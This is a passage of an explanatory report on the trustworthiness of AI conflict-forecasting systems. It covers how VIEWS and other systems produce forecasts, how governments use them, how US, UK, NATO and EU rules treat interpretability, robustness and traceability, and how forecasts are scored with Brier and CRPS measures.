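# Trustworthiness requirements for AI forecasting systems in security: interpretability, robustness, security and traceability

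## How AI forecasts of conflict are made and who uses them

Conflict forecasting means regularly estimating where political violence will start, continue or worsen, and how many people it will kill. Foreign ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and United Nations agencies use these estimates to choose which countries to watch and what to prepare for. AI now does much of this estimating. Statistical models learn patterns from records of past wars, and more recently language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to forecast from news reports. If a forecast is wrong or has been tampered with, help can go to the wrong place or an alarm can be raised about the wrong government. Under official principles, a system should therefore be secure against outside tampering as well as accurate, and it should keep working when data arrive late or the world changes. People should be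 able to understand how it reaches its numbers, and anyone with a reason to ask should be able to trace a forecast back to its sources.

### From a news report to a number

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University jointly run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which has issued monthly forecasts since 2018. VIEWS is convenient to follow from end to end because the team publishes its forecasts and code. Its *Model Directory* lists five successive models. The newest, fatalities003, took over in November 2025.

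AI forecasts of conflict start with reports of fighting. Suppose a news agency reports that soldiers and paramilitaries clashed over a town in Sudan and that twelve people died. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which supplies the main input to VIEWS, turn the report into an event record with a date, a place, the two sides and an estimate of the deaths. UCDP issues provisional records every month and a final dataset once a year. VIEWS also uses data from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an independent monitor that records protests as well as fighting, as one predictor among many. The two organisations count differently, so a model's forecasts can depend on which organisation's data it was trained on.

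UCDP's definition of conflict limits what VIEWS can forecast. According to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the current forecasts cover only "state-based" conflict, in which at least one side is a government and the dispute concerns control of the state or of territory. They exclude a war between two drug cartels, for example, or a militia's massacre of villagers. The models that ran from 2018 to 2021 covered such violence, and the team plans to include it again.

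VIEWS next sorts the events into two kinds of unit. One is the country-month, for every country in the world. The other is a month in a single square of a grid over Africa and the Middle East, with each square about 55×55 km at the equator. The team then attaches features, the model's input variables, to each unit. These include the number of people who died there in recent months, climate conditions, geography, political institutions, infant mortality and school enrolment.

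Then comes training. To build a model that looks six months ahead, a program pairs the features of each country in a given month with the deaths recorded there six months later, and adjusts the model until its estimates fit tens of thousands of such pairs as closely as they can without simply memorising them. No single model does the whole job. The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) has a regional version of VIEWS, and ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes how it combines the outputs of many sub-models into two "ensembles", one for countries and one for grid squares, on the reasoning that a crowd is wiser than the individuals in it. (A crowd is also harder to question about its reasons.)

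The VIEWS team has to test its models on a different period from the one it trains them on. For the forecasts that used data up to August 2023, it trained the models on data from January 1990 to December 2017 and calibrated them on data from January 2018 to December 2021. It then added UCDP's provisional monthly records from January 2022 onwards and forecast September 2023 to August 2026. To evaluate a model, the team sets aside a further 48 months of data that were not used to train or calibrate it, and compares the model's forecasts with what was recorded.

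Each month, VIEWS produces a table of forecasts that runs 36 months into the future. For each of those months, the table gives the expected number of battle deaths in every country and grid square, along with the probability of at least 25 deaths in the country or at least one in the grid square. Users can view the figures on a map-based dashboard, download them, or have their own software fetch them. The forecasts arrive a little late. VIEWS posted those for April 2026 to March 2029 on 30 April 2026, the last day of the first month they cover.

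The figures in the table are easy to misread. For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan, while UCDP's provisional records for 2025 already showed about 59,600 in Ukraine and 7,200 in Sudan. The lower figure for Sudan is not necessarily good news, because it is a mean over many possible versions of the year, including some in which the war ends, and PRIO says that its forecasts tend to err on the conservative side. The change in the forecast was more informative. The projection for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, and Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it a "clear warning bell".

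PRIO also reports that the system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten of 2023. But wars tend to persist, so copying the previous year's list would also get some of those right. Forecasters call a simple rule like this a baseline, and a hit rate means little without comparing it to one.

Other systems use different data and methods. ACLED's own forecasting system, CAST, predicts the number of events such as battles over four-week periods. ACLED's *CAST methodology* explains that a model built from decision trees makes separate estimates for provinces, countries and the world, which are then reconciled in a further step. The model trains quickly enough for ACLED to retune it every week. ConflictForecast, a project of academic economists, draws most of its features from news text by measuring how much coverage different topics receive. The European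 Commission's Global Conflict Risk Index relies on slow-moving national conditions, such as income and type of government, to rate the risk of violence over the coming years. The German Federal Foreign Office uses its PREVIEW system to combine conflict data, models and maps for its own early warning.

Statistical systems struggle to forecast conflict where a warning would be most useful. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), a record of a European Commission workshop, reports that machine learning works best in places that are already unstable and struggles with onset, the start of violence in a place that has recently been peaceful.

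### Forecasters that read

A statistical system estimates only the quantities its builders chose. After a ceasefire, an official who wants to know whether fighting will resume by March will not find the answer in a table of expected deaths, but can put the question directly to a language model.

Such a forecaster needs a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. For example, a question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asks how many people will die in conflicts and protests in Africa during 2026, and it will be settled using ACLED's figures. Given the ceasefire question, a program built around a language model would search for the text of the agreement, reports of violations and statements by the commanders. It would look up how often comparable ceasefires had broken down within a few months, adjust that rate based on what it had read, and give a probability with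 its reasons. It can repeat the process the next day.

Professional forecasters are most impressed by how widely AI systems read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent (a language model that can search and act by itself) that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDF files. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company behind the agent, estimates that a language model does in half an hour what would take a person a week. Agents cannot open some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in an ongoing tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

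*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters. On its scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering "50-50" scores 50. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional forecasting record) score 68.9, and ordinary people score 62.8. The humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus contest is specifically about war, and one Metaculus question concerned the Pope's travel plans. The results make it plausible that a language model can forecast a ceasefire about as well as a skilled person can, but they do not measure that ability.

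### Who receives the forecasts

In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a yearly report to a funder, the VIEWS team says that the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts for internal planning. Citing political sensitivity, the team adds that it is "rarely made privy to how the forecasts are used". More than 2,300 people or organisations downloaded its data over 5,500 times in 2025 from a UN platform for humanitarian data, but download counts do not show whether the data influenced any decisions.

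Aid planning is the exception. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has contracted VIEWS to help design a fund that would release money before a food crisis peaks. One of the fund's triggers would be a conflict index built on the VIEWS forecasts. The fund had not opened when the team reported in February 2026. If it opens, the forecasts will have a new use, helping to release money under a rule agreed beforehand when the index crosses a threshold.

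Defence ministries have shown a more exploratory interest. Canada's defence ministry runs a competition in which ten teams forecast deaths in armed conflict from data compiled by VIEWS, and it asks for machine-generated explanations along with the forecasts. The contest is research, and the VIEWS team says it involves no operational use of VIEWS. The American armed forces went further in Afghanistan, where they used a system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks.

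Many civilian officials do not yet use these tools. In a survey described by Schvitz and colleagues, most of the policymakers who responded worked regularly with quantitative data, but few had adopted AI tools. They blamed poor access, lack of training and doubts about the data. Speakers at the same workshop said that desk officers want to know who is fighting, where, and how many people are affected, which a probability alone does not provide. Officials may also fail to act on a warning they have read and believe. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, attributes this to limited political will, vague mandates and the demands of crises already under way.

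### What is public about intelligence work

Intelligence services have used AI for years, but there is little public evidence on forecasting. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed British and American officials who produce or use assessments of instability. They found that people still did most of the work of warning leaders about coming crises and used AI tools only for particular tasks. They also concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, though that conclusion dates from April 2025, before the recent improvements in language models.

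The CIA has since moved quickly, at least by its own account. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). No person took part in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft, check findings and spot trends, while humans keep the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. By the summer the director, John Ratcliffe, was saying that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026). Private firms are selling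 into the same market. In late October 2026, Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, a tool that rates the risk of conflict and protest in a given country (Intelligence Online, *IA prédictive*, 2026).

The tools' existence and general purpose are public, but which questions the agencies put to them, how often the answers prove right and whether a leader has ever acted on one remain secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation from November 2026, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and guarded public statements. It found that Britain exempts its agencies from many of the AI rules that bind other bodies. Monnier and colleagues argue that aid agencies' early-warning systems lag far behind those in defence and intelligence. That may well be true, but without published scores nobody outside can check whether the secret systems forecast better.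 Almost all the testable evidence on the trustworthiness of conflict forecasts therefore comes from open systems such as VIEWS.

### One warning, five questions

A foreign ministry official on the Africa desk might see on a dashboard that the chance of at least 25 battle deaths next month has risen from 4 to 20 per cent in a country that has had no fighting for three years.

Accuracy is how closely forecasts match what later happens. The official would like to know whether violence followed about one in five of the system's earlier 20 per cent forecasts.

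Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand, from the model itself, how it reaches its output. With an interpretable model, an analyst can tell whether a forecast changed because of a shooting at the border, a failed harvest or a democracy index that the analysts don't trust.

The government cut the mobile network last week and few reports are getting out. With full reports, the 20 per cent figure might have been 5 or 50 per cent. Whether the official can rely on it at all depends on the system's robustness, which is the degree to which its performance holds when inputs are missing, noisy or revised, or when the world changes.

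Security is resistance to people who try to corrupt, mislead, steal or disable the system. A neighbouring state that wanted an excuse to send troops might have planted the stories about rebels gathering in the hills, so the official has to ask whether planted stories would have misled the system.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and people produced a given forecast. It matters most after a decision has been made, for example when a parliamentary committee asks why the ministry withdrew its staff because of the warning, or why it left them there. Somebody then has to establish which month's data produced the 20 per cent figure, whether the forecasters had just changed models (as VIEWS did in November 2025), and who passed the figure to the minister.

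## What governments and defence bodies require

The official who received the 20 per cent warning may work under detailed rules or almost none, depending on the country and the employer. American intelligence analysts have a directive on how to put a probability into words. British defence staff have a manual covering the AI they build or buy. In the European Union, the AI Act covers much of what a foreign ministry does but contains few requirements for a system that forecasts wars. None of these texts is specific to conflict forecasting. Most are rules that organisations set for themselves, and the American ones changed considerably in 2026.

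### A probability in words

The oldest of these rules, *Analytic Standards* (2015), does not mention AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued it as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 and has since amended it. The directive is still in force and applies to every analytic product the agencies issue, so it should cover the report that the CIA generated this year without a human author.

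An analyst who gives a likelihood has to choose from a fixed scale:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

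On this scale, the Africa desk's warning has gone from "remote" (4 per cent) to either "very unlikely" or "unlikely" (20 per cent, the boundary between the two bands). A minister could find either phrase reassuring, even though the risk has grown fivefold. The word would stay "unlikely" if the risk rose further, from 21 to 44 per cent. Another standard in the directive partly makes up for this: analysts should explain how a judgement differs from their previous one.

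ICD 203 sets nine "tradecraft" standards, several of which resemble later requirements for AI. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and distinguish evidence from assumptions. They may state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as the judgement's probability, because readers confuse the two.

Each agency must review its own products against the standards and report to ODNI every year, and ODNI prepares findings for Congress. Congress made such reviews a legal requirement in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Accuracy is one of the standards, but the directive does not require anyone to count how often events judged "likely" happened.

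Analysts may rarely use the scale. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The writer defines "quite unlikely" as less than 30 per cent, which matches none of the scale's seven bands.

### Principles and questions

In February 2020 the defence department became the first American security body to adopt principles for AI, declaring that its AI would be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The intelligence agencies followed in July. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) quotes John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, on the need to act on the technology's "ethical implications".

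In the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, US intelligence agencies promise transparency "within the bounds of security" and best practices for accuracy and for resisting adversaries. The principles do not modify or override any law. The practical detail is in a companion guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), which is explicitly "not a checklist" and consists mostly of questions for staff to work through.

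Some of the guide's questions suit a forecasting system well. They cover whether an auditor will be able to tell which model version was in use at a given moment and which data produced which output, how much drift from the original performance is acceptable, and how staff would reply to a reader of the forecast who asked, "How do you know this?" An agency that answered all of them in writing would have most of what the parliamentary committee needs, but the guide does not require it to show the answers to anyone outside.

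NATO adopted six "principles of responsible use" in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. It combines explainability and traceability in a single principle, under which AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". All member governments agreed to it as a political commitment, which no court can enforce. Verification can take place at NATO level, national level or both. NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members put the principles into practice.

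### What changed in Washington

The United States tightened its rules in January 2025 and loosened them in June 2026. The tightening began with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), and a companion framework that set minimum practices for managing risk. On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, ODNI issued a directive for all the intelligence agencies.

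ICD 505, ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected shifts in performance, enter every model in a registry and track its origins throughout its life. They must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. Where relevant, agencies must also design the AI so that analysts can still meet ICD 203 and a companion directive on citing sources. ICD 505 also gave the 2020 ethics guide some force by making adherence to such guidance part of the minimum protection for privacy and civil liberties.

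An agency can waive the minimum risk practices if it reports the waiver within three days. Most of the directive also does not apply to free public tools that the agency has not modified.

The new administration at first made only technical amendments to ICD 505. Then, on 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, and controllable if they can monitor and correct it. The memorandum does not require systems to be explainable, interpretable or traceable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption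 first.

It is unclear how this affected ICD 505, because the memorandum does not name it. The directive cites several statutes as its authority, and a president cannot rescind statutes, so the audits and the registry may well survive. Its section on managing risk is less likely to survive, because it takes its minimum practices from NSM-25 and the companion framework.

The defence department's five principles are in a similar position. NSPM-11 does not withdraw them, but the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) must bring all relevant policies into line with it. The new memorandum has close counterparts to the principles "reliable" and "governable", but none to "traceable".

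The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a governance policy for national-security systems, and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. Outsiders may never see all of this material, because the memorandum also called for a classified annex and provides for publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's policies will become contract requirements for private suppliers.

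An order in September told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some agencies still say "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The US Intelligence Community has adopted the new term, and its web page now offers the *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. The page also still lists the risk framework that accompanied NSM-25, without mentioning any change in its status.

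For now, ICD 505 and NSPM-11 both use an older statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals set by people. The definition therefore covers decision-tree models of battle deaths as well as chatbots.

### Britain's "must" and "should"

The British Ministry of Defence has published a much more detailed text, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In 2025 the ministry described it as its principal policy framework for AI. It binds only the ministry's own staff, so a Foreign Office official who looks at the same VIEWS map has no duties under it.

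JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. Staff must record the provenance of data from its collection until the AI takes it in. They must also show that the system responds appropriately to inputs it was not designed for, and analyse threats such as data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in the data from which a model learns. Designing models to be interpretable is good practice rather than compulsory. People who work with a system must understand it well enough to use it responsibly, but this does not necessarily require them to understand any particular output.

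The ministry accepts that explaining an individual decision by a machine-learning system can be "difficult or impossible", and it relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall. That is reasonable for software that recognises tanks in photographs, because the ministry can test it on thousands of photographs. Testing is less reassuring for forecasts of whether a war will start, because wars seldom start in peaceful countries and there are few cases to test on. An analyst who cannot see why such a forecast changed therefore has little other evidence for judging it.

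To show compliance, the board of each major defence organisation must send the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Each organisation has also appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

It is unclear how much of JSP 936 the ministry can meet. The document's cover note describes the requirements as in many ways an "ideal end state" and tells teams that fall short to plan a route to compliance. The second part, which contains the guidance on how to comply, was not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for the ministry's project teams. A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examines the practical difficulties of applying the first part. The research aggregator Pulse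 Augur takes the report as a sign that assurance methods need more work.

### The same word for different duties

Many organisations take their terms from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and offers organisations ways to identify, measure and manage their own risks. NIST does not collect evidence from those who use it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect its technical definitions.

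NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The table compares how NIST and the security bodies treat three of the properties that matter for forecasting.

| Text | Understanding an output | Robustness | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
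| NIST framework (2023) | Explainable: how the system works. Interpretable: what its output means for its purpose | Performance holds in varied circumstances | No separate characteristic; falls under transparency and accountability |
| US defence principles (2020) | Part of "traceable" | No separate definition | Staff understand the technology; methods, data sources and design are auditable |
| NATO principles | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" | Part of "reliability" | Same principle as explainability |
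| ICD 505 (ODNI) | No definition; staff can review and challenge outputs | No definition; agencies test for shifts in performance | Data traceable from input to output; models in a registry |
| NSPM-11 (White House) | No requirement | Performance holds even outside intended conditions | No requirement |
| JSP 936 (Ministry of Defence) | Transparency and explainability, suited to each group of people | Appropriate response to inputs outside the design | Data origins on record; design traceable to requirements |

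The meaning of "traceable" varies the most. In the American defence principles, it chiefly means that the relevant staff understand the technology and that its methods and documentation are open to audit. In ICD 505, it refers to the path of the data. British engineers use it to mean a chain linking each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the ministry admits that machine learning often breaks that chain. A contractor could largely satisfy the Pentagon with good training and documentation and still be unable to tell the committee which month's data produced the 20 per cent figure.

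"Explainable" and "interpretable" are also used in different ways. In NIST's sense, an explanation of the Africa-desk warning might show that a rise in last month's deaths pushed the figure up, while an interpretation would help the official understand what 20 per cent means for a decision about embassy staff. The American intelligence agencies' guide uses the two words almost interchangeably. In JSP 936, an interpretable model comes with explanations and measures of uncertainty. Many machine-learning researchers reserve "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly, and use "explanation" when a separate method accounts for the output afterwards.

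Two similar definitions of "robust" can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. If a forecasting system detects that a country's government has cut the mobile network and withholds its forecast for that country, it has arguably responded appropriately to inputs outside its design, as JSP 936 requires, but it has arguably failed to meet the definition in NSPM-11 because it has not maintained its performance.

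### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is itself a statute with fines for breaking it. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved, so a private contractor doing such work for an intelligence service is also exempt.

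Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a single model can be inside the act and outside it on the same day. Imagine that a European company sells one forecasting system to three customers. A military intelligence service uses it to anticipate attacks on troops, and that use is exempt. A European aid charity uses it to decide where to store food, and that use is covered. (If the aid agency belonged to the United Nations, its legal immunities would probably keep the act from reaching it.)

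The exemption is hard to apply to the foreign ministry, which might use the forecasts both to protect the state against an armed threat and to plan development spending. It could claim the exemption for the first use, but the word "exclusively" makes it difficult to claim for both. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases about surveillance, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The company must comply with the act because it sells the system for civilian as well as military purposes, although the military customer's use remains exempt. If the company had built the system only for military use and a charity later borrowed it, the charity's use would fall under the act.

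Among the systems the act covers, its main requirements apply to those classed as "high-risk". These requirements include documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses relevant here. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and border control, and mostly concerns decisions about individual people. It does not include forecasting how many people will die in a country or a grid square. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to add systems that forecast migration trends, but the final act left them out.

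The system could fall into the high-risk category if an immigration office used the same conflict forecasts when examining individual asylum claims. Developers of general-purpose language models also have duties, such as documenting their models, which would apply to the model inside a forecaster that reads the news. But for ordinary forecasts about countries, removing the national-security exclusion would not by itself give the parliamentary committee the records it wants. Legislators would also have to add conflict forecasting to the high-risk list or write a separate rule.

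### Who should do the checking

The agencies justify overseeing themselves partly by the need for speed. The White House argues that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead. It also presents the new memorandum as preserving clear accountability, with commanders and agency heads still answerable for how their people use the technology (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The British ministry argues that good practice differs from one use to the next, so a detailed general rule would fit many systems badly. Secrecy is also a concern, because an agency that published which sources drive its forecasts would show adversaries what to falsify.

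These are serious points, especially the last. But the American experience shows how fragile internal rules can be. A new president rescinded NSM-25 less than twenty months after it was issued, without needing approval from Congress or a court. Under ICD 505, agencies audit themselves and grant their own waivers. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right enforceable against the government. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

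Secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, but it is a weaker argument against binding law. American intelligence agencies already have a legal duty to review their analysis, and ODNI prepares the findings for Congress without making the underlying intelligence public. A legislature could similarly require each agency to store every AI forecast with its date and model version, score it once the outcome is known, and show the scores to a committee whose members have security clearance. The committee would not need to know the intelligence sources behind any particular forecast.

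## Accuracy and calibration: how a forecast is scored

The percentage of forecasts that turn out right is close to useless for scoring an agency's forecasts of war, because most places have no conflict deaths in most months. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, find no deaths in 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of grid-cell-months. A forecaster who predicted peace everywhere, and so never warned of a war, would be right 87 per cent of the time for countries and 99 per cent of the time for grid cells.

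An event's base rate is the share of cases in which it happens, and it depends on the unit counted, such as a country-month or a country-year. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a new forecasting model, counts 77 countries (40 per cent) with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. The count seems to include criminal violence, since Mexico appears with about 10,000 deaths, but the share is higher than a monthly one mainly because it covers twelve months.

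An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate. *Preventing climate-change related conflict* (Hirblinger, 2026) mentions a tool for forecasting water-related conflict whose first version was claimed to predict conflicts with ten or more casualties with 86 per cent accuracy. If such conflicts occurred in fewer than 14 per cent of the cases it covered, always forecasting no such conflict would have been more accurate.

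### One warning in seven

Suppose a system monitors recently peaceful countries for a total of 10,000 country-months, and violence starts in 1 per cent of those months. The system detects 80 per cent of these onsets and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months that stay peaceful.

| | Violence starts | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
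| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 warnings, or about 14 per cent, are right. The system also gets fewer months right (94.9 per cent) than someone who never warned (99 per cent). Its forecasts are still useful, because the risk is 14 times the usual level when it warns and about 0.2 per cent when it doesn't. For half of the warnings to be right at the same detection rate, the builders would have to cut false alarms from 5 per cent of peaceful months to 0.8 per cent.

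Precision is the share of warnings that prove right (here 14 per cent), and recall is the share of outbreaks the system warned of (80 per cent). Lowering the threshold for a warning usually raises recall and reduces precision. Neither measure gives credit for the 9,405 quiet months. For this reason, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, used a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds to tune the part of their model that predicts whether anyone will die.

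The right balance between missed events and false alarms depends on what a warning sets off. One correct warning in seven is well worth having if a desk officer only has to read a file each time, but the six false alarms are expensive if each leads a ministry to evacuate an embassy. Hirblinger warns that builders tend to set their systems to overpredict, which can waste scarce capacity for prevention.

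*The geometry of conflict* (2026) illustrates overprediction with the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only 7 squares reached that level. Precision was therefore at most 37 per cent, and lower if any of the 7 were outside the 19. Another model, ShapeFinder, predicted 8 such squares. This single example suggests why VIEWS overpredicts, but not how often. The forecast resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths, and some blurring is natural in a forecast of the mean. If a model can predict that fighting will hit one of five neighbouring squares, but not which one, its best estimate of the mean gives each square a fifth of the deaths.

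### Scoring a probability

Sorting forecasts into warnings and non-warnings discards information, because a 19 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk may both fall below the threshold. It is better to score the probabilities themselves.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is necessary but not enough. In the example above, someone who gave every country a 1 per cent risk every month would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not show which countries were at greater risk. Useful forecasts must also be sharp, which means they concentrate probability on a few outcomes or, for a yes-or-no question, give probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on what happens, so a sharp forecast can still be wrong. Statisticians usually look for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

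Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If the Africa desk's system has issued fifty separate warnings of 20 per cent, about ten should have come true, but even if the system is perfectly calibrated, the number could easily be between five and fifteen. Onsets are so rare that a ministry may wait years for fifty such warnings.

The Brier score rewards calibration and sharpness together. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

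Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and perfect foresight scores 0. Always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The Africa desk's 20 per cent forecast would score 0.64 if violence followed and 0.04 if it did not.

An official who fears blame for missing a war might report a 40 per cent chance while believing it is 20. The Brier score discourages this. If the official believes the probability is p and reports f, the official should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when the report matches the belief. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper".

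With rare events, though, Brier scores differ very little. Across the 10,000 country-months, the person who always says 1 per cent scores 0.0099. The warning system would score 0.0089 if it gave 14 per cent with each warning and 0.2 per cent otherwise. It detects four onsets in five, yet its score is only 0.001 better, so a committee comparing only the two scores could understandably decide that the system is not worth keeping.

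### Scoring a number of deaths

Many users want to know how bad the violence could get as well as whether it will start. A single expected death toll doesn't show this. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 per cent chance of two deaths both give an expected toll of 1.2, but only the first calls for disaster planning. Hegre and colleagues therefore argue for forecasting a whole probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible death toll.

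Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the idea of the Brier score to quantities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − S(x))² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to x deaths or fewer. S(x) represents the actual outcome and is 0 for every x below the actual death toll and 1 from that toll upwards. The formula squares the difference between F(x) and S(x) at each possible number of deaths and adds up the results. Lower scores are again better, and the score is in units of deaths. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is the size of the error.

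Hegre and colleagues score two example forecasts. Forecast A gives 90 per cent to no deaths and 10 per cent to 101 deaths. Forecast B gives 50 per cent to no deaths and 50 per cent to 120. If nobody dies, A's curve is at 0.9 between 0 and 101 when it should be at 1, so A scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. B's curve is at 0.5 all the way to 120, so B scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, A's curve is at 0.9 between 0 and 101 when it should be at 0, so A scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. B's curve is off by 0.5 on both sides of the true value, so B scores 30 again.

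| Forecast | If 0 die | If 101 die | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% on 0, 10% on 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 |
| B: 50% on 0, 50% on 120 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The less certain forecast wins, even though A named the exact death toll as a possibility, because A gave it too little weight. But B wins only because the example contains as many massacres as quiet months. If fewer than about 36 per cent of the outcomes were massacres, A would come out ahead. At the real rate for countries, where about 13 per cent of months have any deaths, A would average 11.5 and B would still average 30. (Hegre and colleagues note that real data contain many more zeros than their example.)

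The CRPS is measured in deaths, so a few large wars dominate the average. When Hegre and colleagues scored a forecast of zero deaths everywhere for 2018 to 2023, nine of the ten largest errors came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. If a model misses the start of a small conflict in which 30 people die in a month, the error is averaged over about 190 countries and twelve months. It adds roughly 0.013 to a yearly score that is typically in the tens, so an official who wants early warning of new conflicts would barely notice the miss in the score.

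The VIEWS team uses two further scores that partly correct for this. One sorts death tolls into bins (0, 1–2, 3–5 and so on, up to more than 1,000) and measures the probability the forecast gave to the correct bin, so missing a small conflict can be penalised as heavily as misjudging a large one. The other penalises the range that should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time for being wide and for missing the outcome.

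### Thirteen teams against a simple rule

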